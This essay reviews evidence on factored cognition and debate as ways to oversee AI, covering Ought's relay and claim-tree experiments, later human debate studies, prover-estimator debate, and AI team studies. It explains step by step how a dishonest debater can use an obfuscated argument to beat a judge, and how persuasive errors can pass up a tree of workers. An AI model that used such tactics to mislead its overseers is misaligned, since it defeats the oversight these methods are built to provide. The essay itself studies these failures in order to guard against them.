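Expecting failure either way does not protect supporters' hypothesis from evidence, because a test that could raise their confidence in it must also be able to lower it. In the first row of the table, the person loses about two points of confidence if the experiment fails and gains about 41 if it succeeds. Failure has an overall probability of about 94.5%, so the expected loss and gain are equal. Because failure is so likely and changes their confidence so little, the test will probably teach them little.

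Small losses also add up. Ten independent failures, each with a ratio of 0.91, would lower belief from 50% to about 28%, and about seven would lower it as much as the single failure in the second row. But if ten teams fail because they all use the same awkward software, their failures are not independent, and the tenth adds almost no evidence to the first nine.

The objection does apply to someone who decides only after a failure that failure was to be expected. On the hard problem, it does not apply to Shah, who wrote his comment before the first game. Ought is less clearly exempt. In July 2018 it expected its planned test with isolated workers to provide "cheap evidence". In December, after the first results, it called its experiments exploratory. These statements are compatible, since evidence that is easy to gather can also be weak. But the December statement came too late to show that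 Ought had expected so little from the start.

While planning to scale up the judging games, Stuhlmüller warned that the experiments so far had been meant to get feedback on the setup, "not to gather object-level data". The setup was changing a lot from week to week, and he thought scaling up any earlier version would have been a mistake.

The objection also applies to supporters who never name a test they expect to pass. Ought did name one, the SAT questions. If practised participants with several hours per question had still failed, Ought would have had to count that as serious evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis was therefore testable in principle, but Ought changed direction before collecting this evidence.

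### Results that would have changed minds

If Ought had used the relay's 48 hours better, the result could have mattered to both sides. If one person solves a problem in 45 minutes, a team with a twofold slowdown needs an hour and a half, so 48 hours is enough for 32 such problems. With a tenfold slowdown it is enough for six, and with a fiftyfold slowdown only one. Ought spread the time so thinly that most chains stopped too early to show how slow they were. With eight hours for each of six problems, it could have distinguished a twofold slowdown from one far above tenfold.

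If the teams had solved all six in about twice the solo time, with several players contributing necessary pieces of the solutions, a sceptic's doubts should have noticeably decreased. Wentworth's standard requires a group to get as much done as an individual without any one member doing a very large share of the work. A team does not meet it if one strong player ignores the notes and finishes the problem in ten minutes. Even a success that met this standard might have changed his view only somewhat, because he is more optimistic about splitting up mathematics than about splitting up real-world tasks. Success on questions about long, ambiguous texts should have changed it more.

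Supporters should have lost confidence if practised players had failed on all six problems. Shah thought in retrospect that players could have done much better by agreeing on a protocol in advance, and that he would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns. He would have had fewer reasons to expect improvement if a team with an agreed protocol and 30-minute turns had still been ten times slower than one person.

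Ought (2020) hoped that, in factored evaluation, claim trees of depth 5 would reliably settle a larger set of claims than trees of depth 2, and that the method would eventually work for claims about whole collections of books. Ought's own trees stopped at depth 2, so it did not test deeper ones. If accuracy had stayed flat between depth 1 and depth 5, with the settings fixed in advance, that would have contradicted Ought's stated expectation. A steady rise would have been evidence against the view that splitting up the judgement could not help.

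Goldhaber had thought that if groups in the relay found this kind of problem-solving easy, Ought might go on to hold competitions between teams to find the best strategies. The failure gave him much less to act on, because he could not tell whether the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software had caused it.

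## Whether weak tools, untrained workers or poor tasks explain the results

Ought's researchers mostly attributed the poor results of their experiments to the set-up. They thought that participants had awkward software and little practice, that some tasks may have been a bad fit, and that the results were therefore weak evidence about how well decomposition could work under better conditions. Anyone can offer this explanation after a failure, but it deserves more weight if someone can identify particular faults and later studies that avoided them went better.

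### Handing over work in the relay

Goldhaber could not separate the effects of the problems, the teams and the software, but watching the players gave him firm ideas about the software. Players who joined a long chain faced a huge document and did not know where to look. He wanted each player to be able to hide everything the next player did not need. He also came to think that anyone who splits off part of a problem should first decide what form its answer should take, to make the next worker's job simpler.

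One player's account fits this. Turns went well when an earlier player had left a clear next step. On bad turns, the player opened a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but did not suggest what to do next. Bugs were especially hard to hand over, because finding one often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

Players began to solve this themselves. They marked up their notes to show others what to skip, and some spent whole turns tidying the document. More practice might therefore have helped, but most of the 103 players worked on only a few problems.

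Better software can show the next player a self-contained piece and hide the rest, but someone has to find that piece first. The player who complained about ten-page documents also said that some problems did not always break into pieces people could do without understanding the whole, which is a difficulty with factored cognition itself.

The judging games of 2019 also give some reason to doubt that unskilled participants were the only problem. Ought reported that its own employees found it hard to devise good strategies too. It concluded that a few people needed to give the task their full attention, and that a background in probability and logic helped. One strategy was to ask both experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between their answers, and then to follow it. Another was to ask them for probabilities and for the parts of each answer most likely to mislead. Ought thought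 none of its candidate strategies was sufficient on its own. The software was also a handicap, because Ought had built Mosaic for factored generation and was still writing a replacement that suited the games.

### What caused the claim-tree errors

Ought examined each error the claim-tree method made when using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. The method had accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Many errors had more than one cause, so the counts below add up to more than 21. The last column sorts the causes by the kind of fix Ought proposed.

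| Error | Cause | Trees | Proposed fix | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted | Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 | Let rebuttals make claims; train judges | Tools and training |
| False claim accepted | Single steps were too complex | 8 | More practice; simpler steps, which need larger trees | Training and tree size |
| False claim accepted | Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Let rebuttals make claims; train judges | Tools and training |
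| False claim accepted | Root claim was not clearly false | 3 | Have several people review root claims | Quality control |
| False claim accepted | Expert chose poor rebuttals | 2 | Check rebuttals | Quality control |
| True claim rejected | Evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a convincing small tree | 6 | Deeper trees | Inherent in small trees |
| True claim rejected | Truth of the root claim was ambiguous | 5 | Have several people review root claims | Quality control |
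| True claim rejected | Expert did not give clear enough evidence | 3 | Have several people check the tree | Quality control |
| True claim rejected | Expert wrote an ambiguous claim | 3 | Have several people check the tree | Quality control |
| True claim rejected | Expert wrote overly specific subclaims | 3 | Have several people check the tree | Quality control |

Ought proposed these fixes but did not test them, and said it could not be confident that they would work.

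The rule that rebuttals had to be quotations is the clearest example of a bad tool. In one tree, the root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. In fact, the reviewer was welcoming the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point out this gap, because no quotation from a review can show that something is missing from an argument.

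Another false claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Sometimes a rebuttal of 300 characters would have cleared up this kind of confusion, but the rules allowed only 200. In other cases the necessary context was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Allowing rebuttals to include a statement such as "these characters are adults", backed by its own evidence, would probably have worked in both kinds of case.

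When the evidence was indirect, however, Ought attributed some failures to "fundamental limitations" of factored evaluation with small trees, and expected larger trees to do better. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotations may not convey the scenes' combined effect.

This limitation may have mattered less than the count of six suggests, because Ought lists indirect evidence as the sole cause for only one tree. The other five also had an ambiguous root claim or a mistake by the expert who built the tree. But overlapping causes make the problems harder to fix. Seven of the nine accepted false claims had both missing evidence and overly complex steps, so a better format for rebuttals might not have been enough to get them rejected.

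Splitting an argument into simpler steps also gives judges more steps to wrongly reject. Suppose judges pass each step of a sound four-step argument 90% of the time. If an expert splits every step in two, judges must pass each of the eight new steps about 95% of the time for the whole argument to be as likely to pass. Splitting therefore helps sound arguments only if it cuts the error rate per step by about half or more.

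Ought's diagnosis is also limited as evidence because its staff had built the trees and looked for causes only in the ones that judges got wrong. If complex steps and weak rebuttals were just as common in the trees that judges got right, these faults would do little to explain the errors.

### Programmers with purpose-built software

If poor software and vague tasks caused the relay's trouble, programmers with good software and well-defined tasks should do much better. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming* (Aghayi and LaToza) came close to testing this, although it was not a study of factored cognition. In microtask programming, developers build software through short, self-contained tasks. The experiment also had a control group, which the relay lacked.

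Twenty-eight developers worked in four-hour sessions on the same small online-shopping service. Fourteen worked alone with ordinary programming tools. The other 14 formed two crowds of seven and worked in a web application that showed each person one function at a time and hid the rest of the program. The worker chose a behaviour the function still lacked, wrote a test for it and then wrote the code, all within 15 minutes. Another worker reviewed the result.

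The crowds got an average of 29.5 of the 39 behaviours working, and developers working alone got 5.28. The crowds had seven times as many people but did about 5.6 times as much, so each member produced about 20% less than a person working alone. Aghayi and LaToza put the loss at 25%, based on rounded rates of 1.2 and 1.6 behaviours an hour. Crowd members finished their first task in 44 minutes, compared with 164 minutes for people working alone, but their tasks were much smaller, averaging seven lines of code rather than 51.

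The loss is small considering how much work the crowds threw away. Reviewers rejected 89 of the 224 contributions they looked at, and only 54% of the code that crowd members submitted remained at the end. A panel of programmers who did not know which group had written which code found no significant difference in quality.

The crowds also had to write a test for every new behaviour. In the 41-person relay chain, a test of the function containing the faulty line might have exposed the mistake without anyone having to read the whole program.

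The experiment used only two crowds, and the developers working alone were at some disadvantage because they used a remote connection and spent time installing components and finding their way around about 2,000 lines of existing code. The more serious limitation is that the experimenters did most of the decomposition. They had divided the service into nine parts, written a detailed description of each and given the crowds the outline of every function, so the workers only had to identify the separate behaviours within a function.

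Aghayi and LaToza did not measure how long this preparation took. In an industrial project they had also studied, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks on requirements and design before six workers built a web application over four weeks. If everyone worked full time, the project took four person-weeks of preparation and 24 of construction, though some of the preparation was design work that any project needs.

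Isolating workers can therefore have little effect on performance once someone who sees the whole task has divided it. This supports the view that tools and preparation explain much of the relay's poorer performance. It gives little support to the discovery claim, that workers with limited context can find a good decomposition themselves.

### Debate with better judges and debaters

After 2020, other researchers tested whether a judge who knows little can choose between two experts' answers, which was also the task in Ought's games. These studies did not split the judging among several people, but they varied the participants' skill and how much time they had.

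In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. Some had only the story, some also had quotations the writers had picked, and some had the quotations and the arguments.

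For about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that had misled hurried readers and that people who had read the whole story had picked as the most tempting wrong option. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the quotations as well, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments, so the quotations helped but the arguments added nothing. In pilot tests, varying the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. Parrish and colleagues did not consider these results strong evidence against debate in general, partly because neither writer could reply to the other.

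In their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) addressed that objection. They had writers add counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes for each judgment, and kept only the better half of an initial group of 32 judges. These judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the quotations alone and 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, which is not a significant difference. More time, better judges and a round of replies were therefore not enough to make the arguments help. However, judges in both studies could not ask the writers anything, and they could search the story themselves, so the arguments had less to contribute.

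In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed much more. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges could not read the story, but they could question the debaters for as many rounds as they wanted, with a small penalty for each extra round. They learned the right answer after every debate, so they could improve with practice, and data collection lasted about six months.

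Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge talked to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. The more accurate half of the judges scored at least 90%, although picking out the best judges after the fact overstates their accuracy.

Many of the remaining errors look like ones that practice would reduce. The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the errors, and the judge had stopped too early in 33%, either after one round or just after a change of mind. If the two groups did not overlap and training eliminated both, accuracy would rise to almost 97%. But Bowman, one of the researchers, was less hopeful about easy gains, noting in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that reaching 84% had already taken many months of intensive effort.

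This is the best evidence that untrained workers explain some of the earlier failures. But besides the judges' training, this study differs from the two-turn study in the chance to ask questions, the feedback and the comparison condition, and any of these could be responsible for the better result. It also didn't test the distinctive feature of Ought's games, which was combining verdicts from people who had each seen only a fragment of the debate. Here one judge read the entire debate, which averaged about 1,000 words in total.

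### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (2020) describes a series of debates about physics problems in which Barnes and Christiano fixed one fault after another. Some judges were inattentive, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a screening test. To select careful non-experts, they required new judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters were evasive, so new rules required both sides to state explicit claims.

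Dishonest debaters also used words ambiguously and chose a convenient meaning later. To prevent this, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate had to answer questions about what a statement meant. If the teammate's answer did not match the meaning the debater later chose, the judge could see the inconsistency.

Even with these improvements, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. A simplified example from formal logic shows how such an argument defeats a judge who can check only one branch. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F.

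1. The debater picks a statement A that, as far as anyone knows, has a 50% chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is false, it is the claim that A is true. If A is true, it is the claim that A implies F.
2. The honest debater knows that F is false, and therefore that one of the two claims must be false, but does not know which.
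3. The dishonest debater defends both claims in the same way, with new statements that are each 50% likely to be true. There are now four claims, and still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024.
4. The judge has time to follow one branch to the end. The honest debater has to guess at every fork, so they reach the false claim only once in 1,024 attempts. In all the other cases the judge finds a true claim, and the false argument survives.

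A judge would have to check about 973 of the 1,024 claims to have a 95% chance of finding the error, which removes the advantage of checking a single branch.

The judge also cannot reject every argument that the other side calls flawed, because a dishonest debater can claim that an honest opponent's long, correct argument contains a mistake that is impossible to find. Whether the argument is correct or flawed, one side defends it, the other doubts it without naming a mistake, and the step the judge checks is almost certainly correct.

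Honest arguments can also be long. When Barnes and Christiano wrote one out for a physics problem, it had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

The trick is to choose subclaims that sound like an honest debater's and that are probably true if the answer is right but about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. However, they published examples without a success rate, and they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors.

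Software that displays the argument more clearly won't solve this problem, because neither debater knows where the mistake is. More practice at debating won't solve it either, unless it teaches the honest debater enough physics to find the mistake.

This also casts doubt on one of Ought's own fixes, which was to have the experts in Most Interesting Branch contest only one path so that games would finish. This is safe when the honest expert knows which path contains the error, as someone who has read a short music review usually will, but on a harder subject the expert may have to guess.

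Even if every important question has an argument that people can follow and check, a judge could not tell that argument from an obfuscated one. This problem therefore threatens the honesty claim more than the existence claim. Barnes and Christiano thought it might be an important limitation for IDA as well as for debate. A tree can contain subquestions that the model cannot answer, and the overseer may be unable to tell such a tree from a sound one without unpacking all of it.

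### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes debate rules under which an honest debater no longer has to find the mistake. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge directly.

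Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims of which exactly one is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each of them a 90% chance of being true while also holding that they cannot all be true, and it can therefore reject the conclusion without locating the error. If the prover bets that some subclaim deserves more than 90%, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. Its average gain is

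0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

so obfuscation doesn't pay. The prover can profit only by pointing to a probability that is wrong in a direction it can predict.

The new rules also make life harder for an honest prover, because the estimator can defeat a delicate argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need two assumptions to show that honest provers win. The prover must be able to answer correctly every subclaim its decomposition raises, for nearly all questions. The argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then a step is ρ-stable when

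P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

however the errors are correlated.

Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority. If each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, then in the worst case a quarter of them are always wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. An argument that needs every step to be right is much more fragile. If it has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, then in the worst case exactly one step always fails and the argument fails with it, so ρ is 100. The weakest-link rule makes Ought's claim trees fragile in the same way.

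Stability matters because it determines how strong the reward for honesty is. In a debate with d layers, an honest prover who meets both assumptions earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

P(the prover's answer is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. The reward for being right shrinks quickly as ρ grows. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal. With five layers, that is roughly a thousand debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

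As a precaution, the rules reject an unstable argument even if it is correct. The protection against dishonest provers does not depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that arguments may be stable in fields like empirical science, where many uncertain pieces of evidence point the same way. They also suggest that mathematical proofs, which can fail at any step, may need formal verification by computer instead.

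The theorem is still far from a working method. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it uses the true answers to construct one, and nobody has shown that ordinary training would find one. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. For ten subclaims that is about a billion, so each step must have few subclaims. Three researchers who later joined the project also found an error in the original definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

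The proof also assumes that the human judgments at the bottom of the tree are correct, but Ought's judges disagreed widely even about short quotations from film reviews. Prover-estimator debate addresses errors that nobody can find, but it does not help when judges misjudge the material they are shown.

### Which failures look repairable

The failures that look most fixable are those with a specific cause in the rules or the software. It would be easy to let rebuttals state a claim, provide tests for each piece of a program and shorten handover notes, and the programming study shows that isolation can do little harm in a well-prepared environment. Careless judging also looks at least partly fixable, because trained judges did well when they could question both sides. Nobody retried Ought's tasks with these improvements, so we can only guess how they would affect a tree of workers.

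The case is weaker for discovering decompositions. In the programming study the experimenters divided up the work, and in the debates the debaters had read the whole story. Better tools made it easier to use a decomposition that someone with the full context had already found. This gap matters more for IDA than for debate, where experts can supply the decomposition.

It is unclear whether deeper trees would help with indirect evidence. Ought expected them to capture what a few quotations could not, but they also give judges more chances to reject a sound argument.

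Better tools, trained workers and better tasks do not seem able to fix obfuscation in long arguments that depend on every step. Prover-estimator debate can stop a dishonest expert from winning with such an argument, but only by also rejecting honest experts who have no less fragile argument to offer.

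## The argument that the results count against the hypothesis, and the replies

In a 2022 post, John Wentworth argued that ordinary companies already show how badly people divide cognitive work, even with strong financial reasons to do it well, and that the relay confirmed this. He does not think weak tools or untrained workers were the main problem. He added that decomposition is harder when it is the main strategy for alignment, because people must split every subproblem they meet, and then the subproblems of those. The method may fail if they cannot split even one.

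Wentworth labelled the post a one-sided rant. He said it conveyed his intuitions, not his considered opinion, and that one of its remarks was probably too harsh. A reader complained that a rant leaves others to correct its errors. Wentworth accepted the criticism but thought a quick, frank post was still worth writing.

### The relay as evidence

Wentworth's second-hand description of the relay is not entirely accurate. He said turns lasted five minutes, though he wasn't sure, but they lasted ten. He also said that progress was mostly not cumulative and that this matched the official write-up. The write-up does describe messy notes and slow progress, but players on the Prize Strings problem did build on each other's work.

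Goldhaber and Evans also drew a weaker conclusion than Wentworth did. They asked whether their results showed that the relay is much less efficient than working normally, and answered "not really", because players might improve with experience. They concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on this kind of problem. The relay results are consistent with Wentworth's view, but also with a moderate slowdown, so his argument depends mostly on what he says about companies.

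### What companies show

One of Wentworth's examples is a contract written by a business owner who doesn't know the law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually produce a much better contract than the pair. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could also write code did far better than a designer working with an engineer.

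He used these cases to predict the results of "sandwiching", a type of experiment that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed. In sandwiching, a person without expertise tries to get expert-level work out of a model that has the relevant knowledge. One commenter replied that sandwiching can test many alignment techniques, of which decomposition is only one.

Wentworth attributes these failures to a scarcity of good interfaces. An interface is a boundary between two pieces of work that lets the people on each side know little about the other side. People can reuse an existing interface, which is why he accepts that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work well. But they find it hard to divide a problem that nobody has divided before. He returned to this in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, which recounts a discussion where one person suggests splitting a large project so that teams only need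 to check in about things like budgets and building space. Another replies that this sounds great if you already have a nice way to split it.

Large organisations find workable divisions. *How to partition teams to move fast?*, a debate on the same question, cites SpaceX, which in its early years divided its work into structures, avionics, propulsion and launch. Another commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that nearly all start-ups that sell for more than $100 million have over 100 employees. Wentworth answered that 100 people can obviously do more than one person, because they put in 100 times the hours. Factored cognition requires a group to succeed without any member doing a large share of the thinking, and SpaceX's head of propulsion presumably did a great deal of it.

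Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. By that rule, Aghayi and LaToza's crowds of seven should have done about 2.6 times as much as one programmer, but they did about 5.6 times as much. The experimenters had divided the work for those crowds in advance, which fits Wentworth's distinction between using an interface and finding one.

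Companies are therefore fairly good evidence that people struggle to discover decompositions but, like failed experiments, weaker evidence that none exist.

### Leaky abstractions

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made a related objection based on engineering projects at a previous job. In his experience, ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their understandings of the task overlap heavily. He thinks the project would collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth as long on it, even though the total hours would be the same.

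His reason is that all abstractions are leaky, meaning that a simplified description of one part leaves out details that someone working on another part turns out to need. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises that the users need something slightly different. Byrnes often worked on the algorithms, the lasers, the chips and the users' requirements at once. He wasn't the best person for each job, but the design work needed one person who knew about all of them.

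A comment on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, illustrates the difficulty with a team meeting. Someone who tried an idea last week without success sits quietly until a colleague suggests it, then speaks up. A worker in factored cognition is more like someone who presents a report and leaves. That worker might know exactly what a later worker needs, but is no longer there to notice the need.

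Some versions of HCH reduce this problem by letting workers pass along references to earlier questions, so that anyone who is confused can look up the context. But this only helps workers who know something is missing, and the laser specialist never suspects that the algorithm matters. The objection is mainly about whether workers can discover what matters and how much effort that takes. Byrnes framed it that way himself when he doubted that factored cognition could be both safe enough and capable enough.

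### Whether one bad subproblem is enough

Wentworth's claim about alignment involves a long chain of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a solution requires splitting 200 subproblems, and people have a 99% chance of splitting each one, independently of the others. They would split all 200 only about 13% of the time. With three independent routes of this length, at least one would work about 35% of the time, but real routes would probably share their hardest parts.

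IDA's requirements are somewhat weaker than this. A single subproblem that nobody can split makes IDA fail only if it is unavoidable, it is too large for one worker, and the trained model can't answer it directly. To answer it, the model would have to learn from other questions that people could split.

The more serious version of the worry is that people might split a problem, miss a crucial consideration and never notice. Joe Collman, an alignment researcher who was more hopeful about HCH, replied that a very large tree could spend over 99% of its time on checks. The person at the top could forward the question unchanged to many teams instead of splitting it, and the teams would try different approaches and criticise each other's work, as scientists do.

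Wentworth answered that someone still has to know what to check. If the people at the top don't know which questions matter, they cannot tell when the tree is failing to ask them. Asking another tree for a list of the right questions doesn't help, because that tree would have the same problem. Collman was still fairly confident that a hand-picked team would find what it needed. But he thought the case was harder to make for IDA, the version that someone might actually train, because it cannot use such elaborate structures.

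### Conflicting interests and missing information

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who was also sceptical of HCH, did not accept companies as good evidence against it. Economists' models of why companies exist and where inefficiency comes from depend on the assumption that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in the models disappears, and it is even unclear why large hierarchical companies exist when everyone could work as an independent contractor. The workers in HCH are copies of one person, so they would lack the conflicting interests that cause most of the inefficiency in these models.

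Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same research. He thought a major obstacle was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made a result better or worse. People with selfish motives distort this information, but it is hard to get even when nobody distorts it. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and weren't trying to claim undue credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

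Prices show the difference between the two explanations. They give people an incentive to economise, but people can also learn from them what is scarce, which is useful even to those who agree on everything. A member of Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic where the residents spent hours each week negotiating rules. They then started charging each other $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They already trusted each other to report risks honestly, but the charge still removed most of the negotiation because each person could see how much their plans would cost the rest of the house.

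Wei Dai agreed that prices are useful in this way, but did not think gathering information was the same sort of obstacle as conflict. Detailed, labour-intensive work need not be a big problem for HCH, which in theory has unlimited free labour. Wei Dai asked why shared goals and unlimited labour would still not be enough. The question is a fair challenge to an argument based on companies, because no company has either. It is a weaker defence of IDA, where labour is not free.

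### Persuasive errors

Wentworth also argued that a tree can select for bad answers even if everyone in it means well. He imagined a worker far down the tree who ignores the assigned question and instead sends up an argument, saying that the person at the top urgently needs to hear it. If the argument is gripping, the next worker passes it up, and so does the one after that. A very large tree will produce many such messages by accident, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people find hardest to resist passing on.

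A made-up example shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose each worker asks two subquestions and the tree has 20 layers below the top, so the bottom layer has about a million workers. Ten thousand of them make an ordinary mistake, which each worker above passes on 40% of the time. One makes a gripping mistake, which each worker above passes on 90% of the time. The chance that any of the ordinary mistakes gets past all 20 workers above it is about 1 in 9,000, compared with about 12% for the single gripping mistake.

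The same arithmetic would help the tree if workers passed on true claims more readily than false ones, so Wentworth has to assume that what makes a message gripping is largely unrelated to whether it is true. He thought people would make the problem worse because they tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, and workers are more likely to pass on an answer when that evidence is missing.

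In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how ideas spread between AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as editing files or sending messages. They found that ideas can spread, but often weaken or change over several exchanges. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions nearly stopped them. This suggests that selection of persuasive messages does occur, but that simple measures can partly defend against it. However, the researchers deliberately developed ideas that would spread, and agents may find it easier to resist a strange ideology than a plausible mistake about the question they are working on.

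Wentworth expected copies of himself to watch for persuasive errors and avoid the worst of them. He did not fully trust this intuition, because most people probably think the same about their own copies. He was also more optimistic about workers who could run experiments, since an experiment can contradict a claim that everyone finds convincing.

### Shah's four differences

Rohin Shah, who had predicted problems with the relay before anyone played it, still thought Wentworth relied too heavily on human organisations. He listed four ways a tree of AI systems would differ from a bureaucracy.

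The first was that typical bureaucrats don't much care about the goals of their bureaucracy. Wentworth asked why AI systems that imitate humans would be any better. Shah replied that he was imagining a model trained to do a task about as competently as a person, without a person's other desires. He admitted that producing one might be the hard part, but treated that as a separate problem from how to organise copies of it. He thought that even copies with human desires should have less office politics, because they would all be the same.

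Shah's second point was that developers could work out a sophisticated protocol once and reuse it for every copy, whereas a human organisation has to train each new employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the method's success depended on protocols, they should be central to the proposals and researchers should urgently test them on people. He credited Ought with some work of that kind. The relay's players had to invent a protocol as they went, so the relay did not test a prepared one.

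The third difference was size, since IDA could approximate a tree far larger than any human organisation. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend any scheme by saying it might start to work at enormous scale. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if larger groups already do at least slightly better than smaller ones. He had raised size mainly to warn against relying on intuitions about what a huge tree could do.

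Finally, Shah noted that governments and the public impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore. Another commenter pointed out that safety measures might burden an AI tree in a similar way, for example by requiring every step to be transparent. Shah thought developers would be more careful with such rules than outsiders are with the ones they impose on bureaucracies.

By the end, their views were closer than at the start. Shah conceded that selection for persuasive messages could become a major problem, though he saw no good evidence that it alone makes teams worthless. Each also expected a small team of his own copies to do much better than he could alone. But Wentworth thought his copies would succeed mainly by not using very many of themselves, while Shah thought even a giant number of his would probably be fine if they had time to develop a protocol.

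### Trading examples

Jungwon Byun of Ought thought people could play an "endless and uninteresting game" of finding examples for and against decomposition. Byun was more interested in how alignment researchers should update on results, including what preregistration would look like in the field and how it could record what people had already tried. Wentworth answered that existing organisations provide far more evidence than new experiments, at far lower cost. He also argued that the method works only if the large majority of cognitive problems can be split up, so an endless supply of problems that people split badly would be enough to refute it.

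Wentworth is right that failures count for more here than successes. But his examples come from memory, and nobody has drawn a fair sample of cognitive tasks and checked how many can be decomposed. Companies also tend to take on work that they can divide among employees, so a sample of their work would overstate how often decomposition is possible. Preregistration, which Byun suggests, would have helped with a different problem. Neither side can now fully establish what it expected before the experiments.

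### Teams of identical models

By 2026, researchers could test part of this dispute with teams in which every member was the same AI model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics.

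Shen and colleagues blamed part of the ethical decline on decomposition. When a manager agent divided a task, any constraint it left out of the subtasks tended to get lost. In the consulting teams, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections did not consider them. This looks much like Byrnes's leaky abstractions, with the ethical constraint as the detail missing from the subtask.

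The problem varied by model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents on the consulting tasks fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it didn't shrink at all on one of the software tasks, a system for recommending news articles. Teams of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal. That would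 bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

More capable models did not reliably work better as teams. In the basic team, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders shared a folder but could not message each other. On the sepsis task, the team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

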